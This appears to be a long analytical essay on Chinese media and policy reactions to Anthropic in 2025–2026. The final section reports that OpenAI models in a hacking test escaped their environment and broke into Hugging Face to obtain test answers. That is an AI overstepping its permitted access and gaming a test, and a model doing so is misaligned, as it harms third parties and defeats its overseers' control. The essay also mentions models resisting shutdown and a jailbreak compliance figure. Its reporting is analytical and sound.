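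The cuts also remove the argument, important for safety, that competition between the United States and China makes an AI takeover more likely. In "AI 2027," companies in both countries ignore signs that their systems have developed aims of their own, because each side is afraid of falling behind. With the race cut, the takeover looks to Chinese readers like a technical accident.

### What an open website says about Beijing

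The "AI 2027" website was accessible in mainland China in April 2025, even though the scenario discusses coups against the Chinese Communist Party. The LessWrong authors proposed watching for changes, and expected that if the leadership came to see AGI as a national security matter, it would block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control of discussion at home and issue its own message.

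Readers offered more ordinary explanations for why the essays had not been blocked. The firewall blocks sites on a list, and even a popular new site can take months to be added. "AI 2027" may also have been too obscure for censors to block. Duff found all four essays still accessible about a year later, which weakens the case for delay but not for obscurity. Few people in China will read a long forecast in English, and the Chinese versions already omitted much of what a censor would have removed.

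Duff concluded that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. That is a fair inference about public discussion but a weaker one about what officials think, since the leadership may be discussing strategy in private, as another commenter pointed out.

### Does the technology press reach policymakers?

Duff's most ambitious claim is that writers at outlets such as AI Era and Synced "may have significant influence" over policymakers and key employees of Chinese labs. For example, they might persuade those people that AGI could arrive soon and be hard to control. If so, Americans who write about loss of control are also unintentionally informing Chinese policy.

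His evidence is Matt Sheehan's research on Chinese AI regulation, which describes academics, journalists and corporate researchers following foreign debates and feeding them into the regulatory process. Of these groups, journalists have the least access to that process. The Carnegie Endowment gives a clearer example, a scientist who briefed the Politburo and took up the international arguments about loss of control. A scientist of that rank can read the originals without relying on WeChat summaries.

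The same is true of Xue Lan, the State Council adviser. In April 2026, he and Zeng Yi took part in a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Several sites then carried a Chinese commentary that stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. Many people may have learned about the panel from this commentary, but Xue already knew about it because he had taken part.

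Among the four essays, more press coverage didn't mean more policy attention either. Only six articles covered "Superintelligence Strategy," the only one of the four that a state-backed think tank discussed. This single case suggests that policy researchers find foreign texts for themselves. CAICT's report on AI safety cited Western experiments with models that resist being switched off, which its researchers could have found in the original papers or on WeChat.

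Duff's route would have stronger support if an official cited AI Era, or if a policy paper repeated a mistake found only in the Chinese summaries, such as the 76 pages. Duff cites nothing of this kind. His claim is more plausible for the staff of Chinese labs, who follow technology news for their work. Even so, the press may do little more than alert them to an essay, since many commenters on Zhihu seemed to have read "AI 2027" in English.

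Duff also thought that Western participants in talks between the two countries, whether official or unofficial talks among experts, could assume that their Chinese counterparts knew the basic ideas about advanced AI, and could move on to concrete measures sooner. This assumption seems reasonable for the risks, but not for the remedies. Someone who knows Amodei's essay from a Chinese summary may be familiar with the risks of rogue systems and bioweapons but not know what he wants done about China.

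### How a cut makes an author friendlier

In the original essay, Amodei's caution and his hostility to the Chinese government are part of the same argument. He wrote that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. As in his ChinaTalk interview a year earlier, he therefore wanted chip controls to give democracies time to be cautious.

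When a summary leaves out what Amodei says about China, he comes across only as a worried executive asking the world to be careful. Chinese readers can take "humanity" to include them on equal terms. Controls on chip exports, if the summary mentions them, sound like a general precaution. Wallstreetcn's introduction, for instance, says that Amodei wants strict controls to curb the misuse of AI, without saying whom they target. His plan depends on China falling behind, but a reader of such a summary could reasonably expect him to welcome a joint slowdown with China.

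Amodei's essay called for shared limits in some areas, such as biological weapons and mass surveillance, but it also demanded measures against China. Most of the Chinese articles reported only the call for shared limits.

In the deleted paragraph on the CCP, he also wrote that he bore China no animus and that he greatly admired and respected the Chinese people, who would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Readers of the Wallstreetcn version can still work out that he wants to hold back China's AI industry, but they don't see his main reason or this assurance.

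Chinese readers liked Amodei less when they saw his remarks on China, as they did with the ChinaTalk interview. A year later, about four in five articles on his essay left out the rivalry with China, and AI Era described him as gentle and elegant. The comparison is rough because the texts and audiences differed, but it suggests that some of the goodwill depended on leaving the rivalry out. Readers who knew Amodei only from those summaries would have been puzzled by the rules Anthropic had already made for Chinese customers.

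## Anthropic's restrictions, accusations and policy papers on China

Anthropic does not sell its model Claude in China, and in September 2025 it shut out Chinese-owned companies in other countries too. RTÉ reported that the new rule applied to any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported countries. Those countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Chinese companies had the most to lose. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* mentioned ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

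Anthropic said that some groups were getting around its existing ban through foreign subsidiaries. It argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, so Claude might help a hostile army. It also argued that the subsidiaries might use Claude to train competing models. The rule therefore depends on who owns a company, and it treats a Singapore subsidiary that writes travel guides the same as one that designs drones. That is crude, but ownership is the right test if the concern is that governments can legally force companies to cooperate.

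In December Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies should "put America's national security first." In his written statement, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he cited the ownership rule as proof that Anthropic did so and said it was the only frontier lab to have gone that far. He said the Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, and compared loosening chip controls to admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

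The ban made Anthropic's distrust of the Chinese government credible, because the company gave up customers that its competitors were still willing to serve. It did not make Anthropic's caution about AI more credible.

### The distillation accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They got access through resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. The labs then sent Claude huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a narrow skill, such as writing code, and could train their own models on the replies.

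Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses and from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges. It moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek, the best known of the three abroad, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, or less than 1 percent. Some of its prompts asked for harmless substitutes for questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic suspected that DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic published totals and described its methods but did not release the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

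In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee. The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba's Qwen lab for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba denied the accusation.

Anthropic accepts that distillation is often legitimate, and says that labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. It objected to these campaigns partly because a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards against uses such as bioweapons. It also disputed the common view that the rapid progress of Chinese labs showed export controls were failing. It said that much of the progress came from American models, and that distilling on this scale itself takes advanced chips.

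This may be true, but it makes the case for controls very hard to disprove, because a Chinese lab falling behind can be taken as evidence that the controls work, and one keeping up as evidence of copying. To test the claim, an outsider would need to know how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude, which the number of exchanges doesn't show.

Chinese commentators mostly ignored the export argument and challenged Anthropic's right to complain. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found the phrase 贼喊捉贼 (a thief crying "stop thief") again and again. The Guanxin column on Guancha, a nationalist news site, said Anthropic had itself trained on internet data without permission. The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's accusation.

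Guanxin made a better point about Anthropic's boast that it could trace accounts to individual researchers. The columnist called this the best possible advertisement for open models, because it showed how much a closed provider can see. ChinaTalk objected that companies selling access to open models can watch their customers too, but a customer who downloads an open model and runs it privately escapes that monitoring.

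36Kr was suspicious of the timing because the accusation came out on the day Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis. It called the accusation a lobbying document that used the issue of China to help win a contract dispute. Anthropic may well have chosen the date with Washington in mind, but the Pentagon dispute can't explain why it objected to distillation, which it had already given as a reason for the ownership ban in September and which Chhabra had complained about to the Senate in December.

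### The dispute with the Pentagon

*Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026) opens its account of the dispute in July 2025, when Amodei shook hands with senior defense officials at the announcement that Claude would be the first commercial model of its kind on classified military networks. Yao and Li work at CGAIG, an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai.

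Seven months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove Claude's restrictions on military use. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within days, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a term the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. Anthropic sued, and GMT8 Press reported that the company won a court order blocking the ban on government use.

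Many Chinese readers enjoyed seeing a company that had warned Washington about Chinese technology get the same label as Huawei. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes one outlet calling Anthropic one of Silicon Valley's loudest promoters of the "China AI threat narrative". Several commentators thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by telling Washington that AI was vital to national security, which they argued had given the state a reason to take control of the company. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese researcher, said that "so-called 'national security'" had become a tool for making companies serve the government.

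American officials warn that Chinese law can force companies to help the army and the intelligence services, and Anthropic had used the same argument for its ownership ban. Some Chinese analysts now applied it to the United States, asking why anyone should trust an American model if the Pentagon could make the same demand. The Atlantic Council conceded that this exposes a real contradiction. The comparison is limited, however, because Anthropic could refuse in public and take the government to court. ChinaTalk observed that Chinese companies have to hand over user data when the state asks.

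The business site TMTPost expected idealists like Anthropic to end up "under the wheels of power." ChinaTalk found a similar view among many Chinese observers, who thought China had settled years ago whether companies could set their own limits on military use, by never letting them believe they could. But a February 2025 essay in the *People's Daily* treated responsibility for the mistakes of autonomous weapons as an open problem.

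Another Guancha column, Xinzhi Observatory (心智观察所), was more generous to Anthropic than most American commentary. It argued that Amodei's hard line on China and his refusal of the Pentagon both came from the belief that very capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands unless someone limits it beforehand. The columnist accepted that Anthropic had joined in America's technology competition with China, but thought it did so out of fear that dangerous capabilities would spread, not out of "hostility toward any particular nation."

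Unlike the charge of hypocrisy, the column explains why a company so eager to please American security officials would risk its government business. But the column makes Anthropic sound more even-handed than it is. Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon over two uses of Claude and was willing to allow most others, but it offered Chinese companies no terms.

### The May 2026 paper on 2028

On May 14, three months after the crisis, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which sets out its views on China at length. The company expects AI to be powerful enough by 2028 to alter the balance between nations. Dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic fears that AI could do that work. It cites the surveillance in Xinjiang as an example of what the Communist Party has already done with much weaker tools.

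American and allied companies make the best chips, and Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to their makers' talent, but also to smuggled chips, rented data centers in Southeast Asia and distillation. The company argues that if Washington stopped these practices, it might "lock in a 12-24 month lead," which would then grow because better models help to build their successors.

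In the first scenario, Washington acts, democracies write the rules for AI, and China takes until 2029 or 2030 to reach the abilities American labs have in 2028. In the second, Washington doesn't act, Chinese labs stay close behind, cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries, and the Chinese army gets better at hacking. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and government help in selling American AI abroad.

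Anthropic also argued on safety grounds that closely matched labs are tempted to release models before testing them properly. It noted that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of the previous year. In an American government test, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on shared risks and expected them to go best while the United States had a large lead.

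Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a lead over China would allow time for safety, but the 2028 paper contains no commitment to use the lead that way. In its good scenario the American lead is still growing, so a Chinese reader can fairly ask when the extra time would be used for safety.

### Two critics of the 2028 paper

*Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published an official-sounding response in English, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which treats Anthropic's paper as lobbying. The reporters say that Anthropic disparaged Chinese labs to make itself look better, wanted Washington to hold back its competitors, and hoped to gain from a government campaign for American AI exports. They had some evidence. Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and they cite an analysis in which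 its models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, a price gap that gives it good reason to fear cheaper competitors.

They describe the three policy requests accurately but leave out almost all of Anthropic's reasons for them, including its worries about repression and hacking. They also write that Anthropic called for tougher measures "rather than advocating dialogue and cooperation," though Anthropic's paper has a section in favor of dialogue. That section does say that talks would go best while the United States was far ahead, and quoting it would have strengthened their criticism.

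The Chinese reporters suspected Anthropic of not meaning what it wrote. Jeffrey Ding was just as hostile, but he mostly suspected the company of believing its doctrine too firmly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding, who grew up as an evangelical Christian, compares Anthropic to a church.

Ding examined seven of Anthropic's assumptions. The most important is that AI will change military power almost at once. Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new capability in "weeks, not years." In Ding's research, technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took decades to spread through economies and armies, mainly through dull work like logistics. He doubts that China would be quicker than the United States, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the case for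 chip controls is weaker, because China would have time to build its own chip industry.

Ding also rejected the idea that the world must choose between an American and a Chinese system. The American search company Perplexity, for instance, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He also pointed out that Anthropic had ignored the risk that harsher chip controls would ruin the cooperation on safety it said it wanted. One way to enforce a future agreement would be to build monitoring into chips, but China would be unlikely to accept that from a country cutting off its chip supply.

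Ding is less fair about dates. He mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, but Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to have arrived by 2028, which fits the earlier forecast. A reader complained that Ding had barely considered AI that speeds up its own development, and Anthropic soon published figures that support this complaint. In March 2024 its best model could handle software tasks that take people four minutes. Two years later, its best model could handle tasks that take them 12 hours. This is strong evidence of progress in models, but not of how fast armies will learn to use them, which is the subject of Ding's main argument.

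Ding had expected more debate about the paper. He wrote that many of the people qualified to criticize it now worked for Anthropic or hoped to.

### The offer of a conditional pause

On June 4, three weeks after asking Washington to hold China back, Anthropic raised the possibility of a joint halt to AI development in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Most of the paper describes how much of its own research the company had handed to Claude. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026. In a standard exercise to make a training program run faster, its average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. If this continued, an AI system might eventually design its own successor, and people might lose control of it.

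Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Anthropic said that if there were a way to verify a pause, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," provided that other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. It said that a lab stopping alone would only change who was in front. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and promised research and meetings on the problem.

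News reports made the offer sound bolder. In the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Fortune described Anthropic as urging "a global pause on development." Nolan noted in her opening paragraph that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The Fudan center's analysis of June 17, CGAIG's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), opens with the same two points. According to its summary, Anthropic warned that AI could improve itself "within two years" and called on the world's labs to slow down or pause. Favaro and Clark gave no such date. The timeline in their report labels the stage at which AI builds itself "20XX?". The two years may come from a post by Clark, cited later in the analysis, that put the chance at about 60 percent by the end of 2028. The center also says that a skilled researcher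 would need four to eight hours to achieve a 52-fold speedup. In Anthropic's report, a person needs that long to achieve a fourfold speedup, so the mistake makes Claude look much less impressive than Anthropic claimed.

The rest of the summary is good. It explains that the pause would be conditional and collective, that others would have to verify it, and that both the United States and China would need to take part.

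Most of the center's evidence concerns motive. On June 1, three days before the report, Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale at a valuation of $965 billion. A reputation for safety helps to sell the shares, and figures about Claude's dangers also advertise its abilities. Amodei had not signed a well-known 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and Anthropic released two new models on June 9. These facts are accurate, but some are weak evidence of motive. Anthropic had said it would stop only if others did, so releasing models the next week did not break a promise. Amodei may have chosen not to sign the letter because the models of that time worried him less.

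Much of this criticism came from the United States. The center quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, who accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called its approach "fear-based marketing." It also quotes the scientists Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who thought self-improving AI was much further off. Sacks and Altman had their own quarrels with Anthropic, Sacks as a political opponent and Altman as a competitor.

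The national security section is more original and much harder for Anthropic to answer. The center cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help it use Claude Mythos and plan offensive hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* assumed the targets were China and Iran. A Chinese official considering a joint pause would want to know whether the company proposing it was also helping to break into Chinese networks.

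The analysts don't discuss the best evidence for their case, the May 14 paper in which Anthropic wanted Chinese labs to be one to two years behind. A pause soon after that paper would preserve the American lead. A Chinese lab might still agree to pause if it feared losing control of AI more than it minded being second, but it would want something in return, and Anthropic hadn't offered anything.

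The offer also committed Anthropic to nothing until somebody invented a way to verify a pause and its rivals accepted one, and even then Anthropic only "expected" to join. In February it had dropped its own promise to stop training whenever a model reached a set danger level. The Atlantic Council found Chinese commentators citing that change as proof that ethics lose out to the demands of the state. The June offer did at least specify the conditions for an agreement, which other labs can accept or refuse.

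### Amodei's coalition of democracies

A week later, Amodei addressed both restraint and rivalry in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that voluntary openness about risks was no longer enough and that governments should treat powerful models like aircraft. Independent experts would test each model for its usefulness in hacking and making biological weapons, its ability to automate AI research, and the danger of losing control of it. The government could then block its release. He also made proposals on job losses, faster approval of medicines and limits on state surveillance.

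In the last part he called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join. But members would have to reject using AI for repression, so the Chinese government could join only by giving up practices it considers necessary.

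The essay combines a call for shared restraint with a demand for measures against China, so readers could stress either half. 新浪网's *Anthropic 万字长文：AI 自律时代，结束了* (2026), whose title announces the end of AI's self-regulation, called the essay a landmark in AI governance and described it as striking that the toughest demand for regulation in Silicon Valley came from a leading lab. The Decoder stressed the half directed against China in its headline, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

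The Chinese press no longer always hid Amodei's opinion of China either. The same month, Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished a WeChat account's translation of a long interview with him, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). According to the summary at the top, he regards China negatively and wants chip controls. The translator added a note that his remarks have never been very friendly to "the great Eastern country" (东方大国) and told readers to judge for themselves. This was more honest than the translations of his January essay that left out the party.

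*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), an analysis of the essay by CGAIG, the Fudan center, is the most careful Chinese reading of Anthropic in this period. Yao Xu and Guo Borui summarize Amodei's five policy areas, including the coalition and the chip controls, before turning to his commercial interests and his politics. They write that safety claims and commercial interests are "not necessarily in opposition" and can reinforce each other.

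Their main commercial argument is that compulsory testing would hardly affect Anthropic, which already does it, but would burden startups, universities and open-source developers. But according to The Decoder, the detailed proposal Anthropic published with the essay applies only to developers that train very large models and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research, so a university lab would be exempt. The argument holds better for large companies that give their models away, because a government can't easily recall a model once people have downloaded it.

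Yao and Guo noted that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, and asked why a policy for the safety of humanity should stop at the border. Amodei did defend using such weapons against foreign enemies, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Yao and Guo left out his demand that autonomous weapons everywhere be accountable to courts, legislatures and senior officers, but that demand would do little to reassure Beijing because the courts and officers would be American.

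They also suggest that Amodei was trying to repair relations with the Trump administration. That motive can't explain his support for chip controls, which he had wanted since at least January 2025, a year before the quarrel with the Pentagon. It also doesn't fit well with the rest of the essay, where he asked for stricter tests than the White House favored and for limits on the surveillance at issue in that quarrel.

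If he did hope for better relations, he was quickly disappointed. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users apart by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 2. Yao and Guo concluded that a company which ties itself to national strategy may become a victim of it.

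### The hidden check in Claude Code

On the day the order ended, a Reddit user took apart Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found checks that the company had not disclosed. Since April, the tool had checked whether a computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time and whether its connection ran through addresses linked to Chinese companies and labs. It reported the results in a code that Anthropic's servers could read. For a Chinese time zone, for example, it wrote the date with slashes instead of dashes, and it swapped the apostrophe in "Today's date is" for one of several characters that look the same to a human reader.

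An Anthropic engineer said the code was an experiment from March to combat unauthorized resellers and distillation, and that his team had been meaning to remove it. Anthropic removed it on July 1. Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude Code.

The Chinese government responded on July 8 with a warning on the industry ministry's vulnerability database about a serious "backdoor" in Claude Code that could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. Reuters' *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropics Claude Code* reports that the government told organizations to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. Anthropic told AFP that the mechanism was meant to prevent abuse, according to *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026).

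A backdoor usually means a secret way into a system, whereas the researchers described a secret label on outgoing messages. But the ministry was right that the tool passed on information about its users without telling them. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reached much the same judgment. Anthropic had a believable reason to look for resellers, whose accounts it had been closing for months, but no good reason to hide the check inside punctuation on customers' own computers. For Chinese critics, the hidden check was much better evidence than the date of a share sale, since anyone able to reverse-engineer the program could confirm it.

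In its warning, the ministry's platform allowed people to keep using Claude Code if they upgraded. Many Chinese programmers evidently used it even though Anthropic officially bars users in China.

On August 30, the state broadcaster's social media account, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), drew far broader conclusions in *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease," 2026). Yuyuan Tantian starts from Amodei's promise that AI could make the world wonderful, and asks how a company that believes it is saving humanity came to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony" (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026, English version edited by Sinocism). It argues that people with so grand a purpose see little harm in collecting some data or skipping some consent.

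Some of the article's evidence is weak. It criticizes a setting that lets Claude Code act without asking permission, but users have to turn that setting on, and its name begins with "dangerously." Its criticism of an automatic mode, in which the tool judges which actions are safe, is stronger because Anthropic made that mode the default on August 14. Even so, a programming tool's settings are far from enough to show that a whole country is diseased.

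Yuyuan Tantian also blamed Washington for weak supervision, complaining that an executive order had cut the government's access to new models before release from 90 days to 30 and left participation voluntary. Amodei had made almost the same complaint in June, when he asked for binding tests. The account was criticizing the United States for not adopting a policy that Anthropic itself supported, though its article gave no sign of this.

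### Belief, profit and national interest

Chinese analysts distinguish Anthropic's safety claims from its other aims, some of them carefully. Weijin Research, an independent firm that ChinaTalk quotes, described safety as both a moral standard and "a powerful commercial moat" that helped win business and government customers. 元变量's *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”*, a hostile commentary published on the news site ifeng in November 2026, traced Amodei's ideas to his father's death from an illness that soon became curable and to his own cancer. The writer accepted that Amodei's fears about AI were real, but complained that his positions kept coinciding with his company's profits and power.

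Most of the evidence in these accounts is weak because it shows that Anthropic benefits from its safety policies, which would be true whether or not the company believed in them. Cases where safety cost the company money are more informative. Anthropic said in court that the Pentagon's action could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and it accepted losses by holding back Mythos. The Fudan center reports the Pentagon dispute but calls it a core part of the company's "safety narrative." If a costly refusal counts as marketing, no action by Anthropic could be evidence that it is sincere.

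Anthropic stated the national aim openly, to the Senate and again in the 2028 paper. Chinese critics often treat it as a cover for profit, but the company also lost customers because of the ownership ban. The simplest explanation for both the ban and the refusal is that Anthropic believes AI is dangerous and that China must not lead in it. Chinese readers have little reason to find this reassuring, because a company that sincerely wants China behind would not change its policy for access to the Chinese market, as one that only wanted profit might.

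In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who would have to stop work in a joint pause, wrote in a widely read blog post that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race," since other companies would carry on without him. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his explanation of why the best AI should be cheap and open to everyone. He did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it, and he especially did not want Anthropic to be in control.

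## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. On July 21, OpenAI admitted that the agent had been running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. By then Hugging Face had revealed that leading commercial models had refused to help it analyze the attack, and that it had used a Chinese model instead. Reporters could therefore lead with the loss of control over a model, the way American safeguards had hindered the analysis, or the Chinese model's help. Chinese outlets mostly led with the Chinese model's help, while Western outlets were divided.

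### What the two companies disclosed

OpenAI (2026) says it was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model in an isolated environment and reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It later added that the stronger model was a research prototype, which it had since deactivated, and that the models had also used exposed login details on four other services.

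Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort alerts, had detected the intrusion. To reconstruct what the agent had done, staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker.

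Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, for the analysis and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

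OpenAI's statement mentions neither the refusals nor China. It credits Hugging Face's "own open-source models" with the reconstruction, so a reader might think Hugging Face built them.

### Which fact came first

Parts of the American press were already treating the Chinese model as the main story before anyone knew OpenAI was involved. On July 20, Fortune (2026) mentioned the model in a headline, along with the American guardrails that had hampered the defense, and wrote that this part of the disclosure had received more attention than the attack itself.

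After OpenAI's admission, news stories began to lead with the loss of control. In their July 21 headline for Fortune, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote that OpenAI's models "secretly broke out of a secure test environment." O'Brien (2026) began with the same escape in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, published by the Associated Press the next day, as did the German broadcaster DW. The version of the AP explainer on the website of the New York radio station WNYC mentions the Chinese model late, in a section on open and closed AI.

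"Rogue" can suggest a machine with evil plans. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. The headline of Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) instead presents the breach as an accident. That is fair to OpenAI's staff but misleading about the models, which broke in as a step toward passing the test. The article opens by reporting that the incident had prompted new calls for curbs on AI.

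Reuters drew nearly the opposite lesson on July 22. Soni and Singh (2026) opened with the fear that guardrails on American models could drive customers toward Chinese competitors, and mentioned the escape only in the third paragraph. They also quoted an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who warned against simply removing the safeguards. Within two days, American readers had seen the same incident presented as a reason for both more and fewer restrictions on AI.

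The Chinese outlet Guancha (观察者网) published *OpenAI模型“越狱”攻击，救场的竟是中国AI工具* on July 22, 2026. The headline means roughly "OpenAI models 'break out' and attack, and surprisingly a Chinese AI tool comes to the rescue." The word for breaking out, 越狱 (*yueyu*), is also the Chinese for "jailbreak," which in English usually means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. An English reader relying on machine translation could easily conclude that hackers had tampered with OpenAI's models.

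Apart from its headline, the article is quite informative. It quotes OpenAI at length on how the models cheated and Hugging Face on why the commercial models refused, but the Hugging Face quotation stops one paragraph before the warning against blaming safeguards. The article then reports, apparently from American media, that only Chinese models currently offer the free access users need. That claim is too strong, because Meta and Mistral also release open-weight models, though Hugging Face might not have found them good enough.

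The *Global Times* ran a longer article in English on July 23, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). It begins with the refusals and GLM-5.2, and does not name OpenAI until the fifth paragraph. It never reports that OpenAI had been testing the models or had lost control of them. It mentions only an agent "built with OpenAI technology," a phrase from the Reuters story that could describe anyone's tool.

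This omission is strange for a newspaper that enjoys embarrassing American companies, since the failed test was the most embarrassing fact available. The article probably left it out because its main subject is American plans to restrict Chinese models, which take up half the text. For that subject, the useful facts were that American models had failed and a Chinese one had worked. Chen Jing, an expert quoted in the article, called the refusals an irony of America's "national security guardrails." But the filters that stopped Hugging Face exist to prevent misuse by anyone, and here they hindered an American company.

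TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, also began with the attention Zhipu was getting. But *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate* (Wu, 2026) gave a full account of the test and the escape, and its headline described GLM-5.2's part more accurately than most Western headlines did.

### How much the Chinese model did

The story returned to the news in early August, when Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave interviews on American television. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026), on the British site TechRadar, covered the model's role. The Chinese state radio channel Global News Radio (环球资讯广播) reported on one of the interviews. By then, outlets had given very different accounts of what GLM-5.2 had done.

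| Date | Outlet | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | Fortune | Detected the attack and helped show its scope |
| July 22 | Reuters (Soni and Singh) | Helped "rein in" the agent |
| July 22 | Guancha | Provided protection (提供保护) |
| July 23 | TechNode (Wu) | Helped investigate |
| July 23 | *Global Times* (Chen and colleagues) | Helped "rein in" the agent |
| August 3 | TechRadar (Udinmwen) | "Contained" the agent |
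| August 3 | Global News Radio | Helped intercept the attack (拦截) |

Only TechNode's description matches Hugging Face's own. Monitoring software detected the intrusion, staff closed the holes and replaced the stolen credentials, and GLM-5.2 analyzed the log. The model identified which credentials the agent had touched, and this probably made it easier to lock the agent out. It is therefore reasonable to say that GLM-5.2 helped the defense, but not that it contained the agent.

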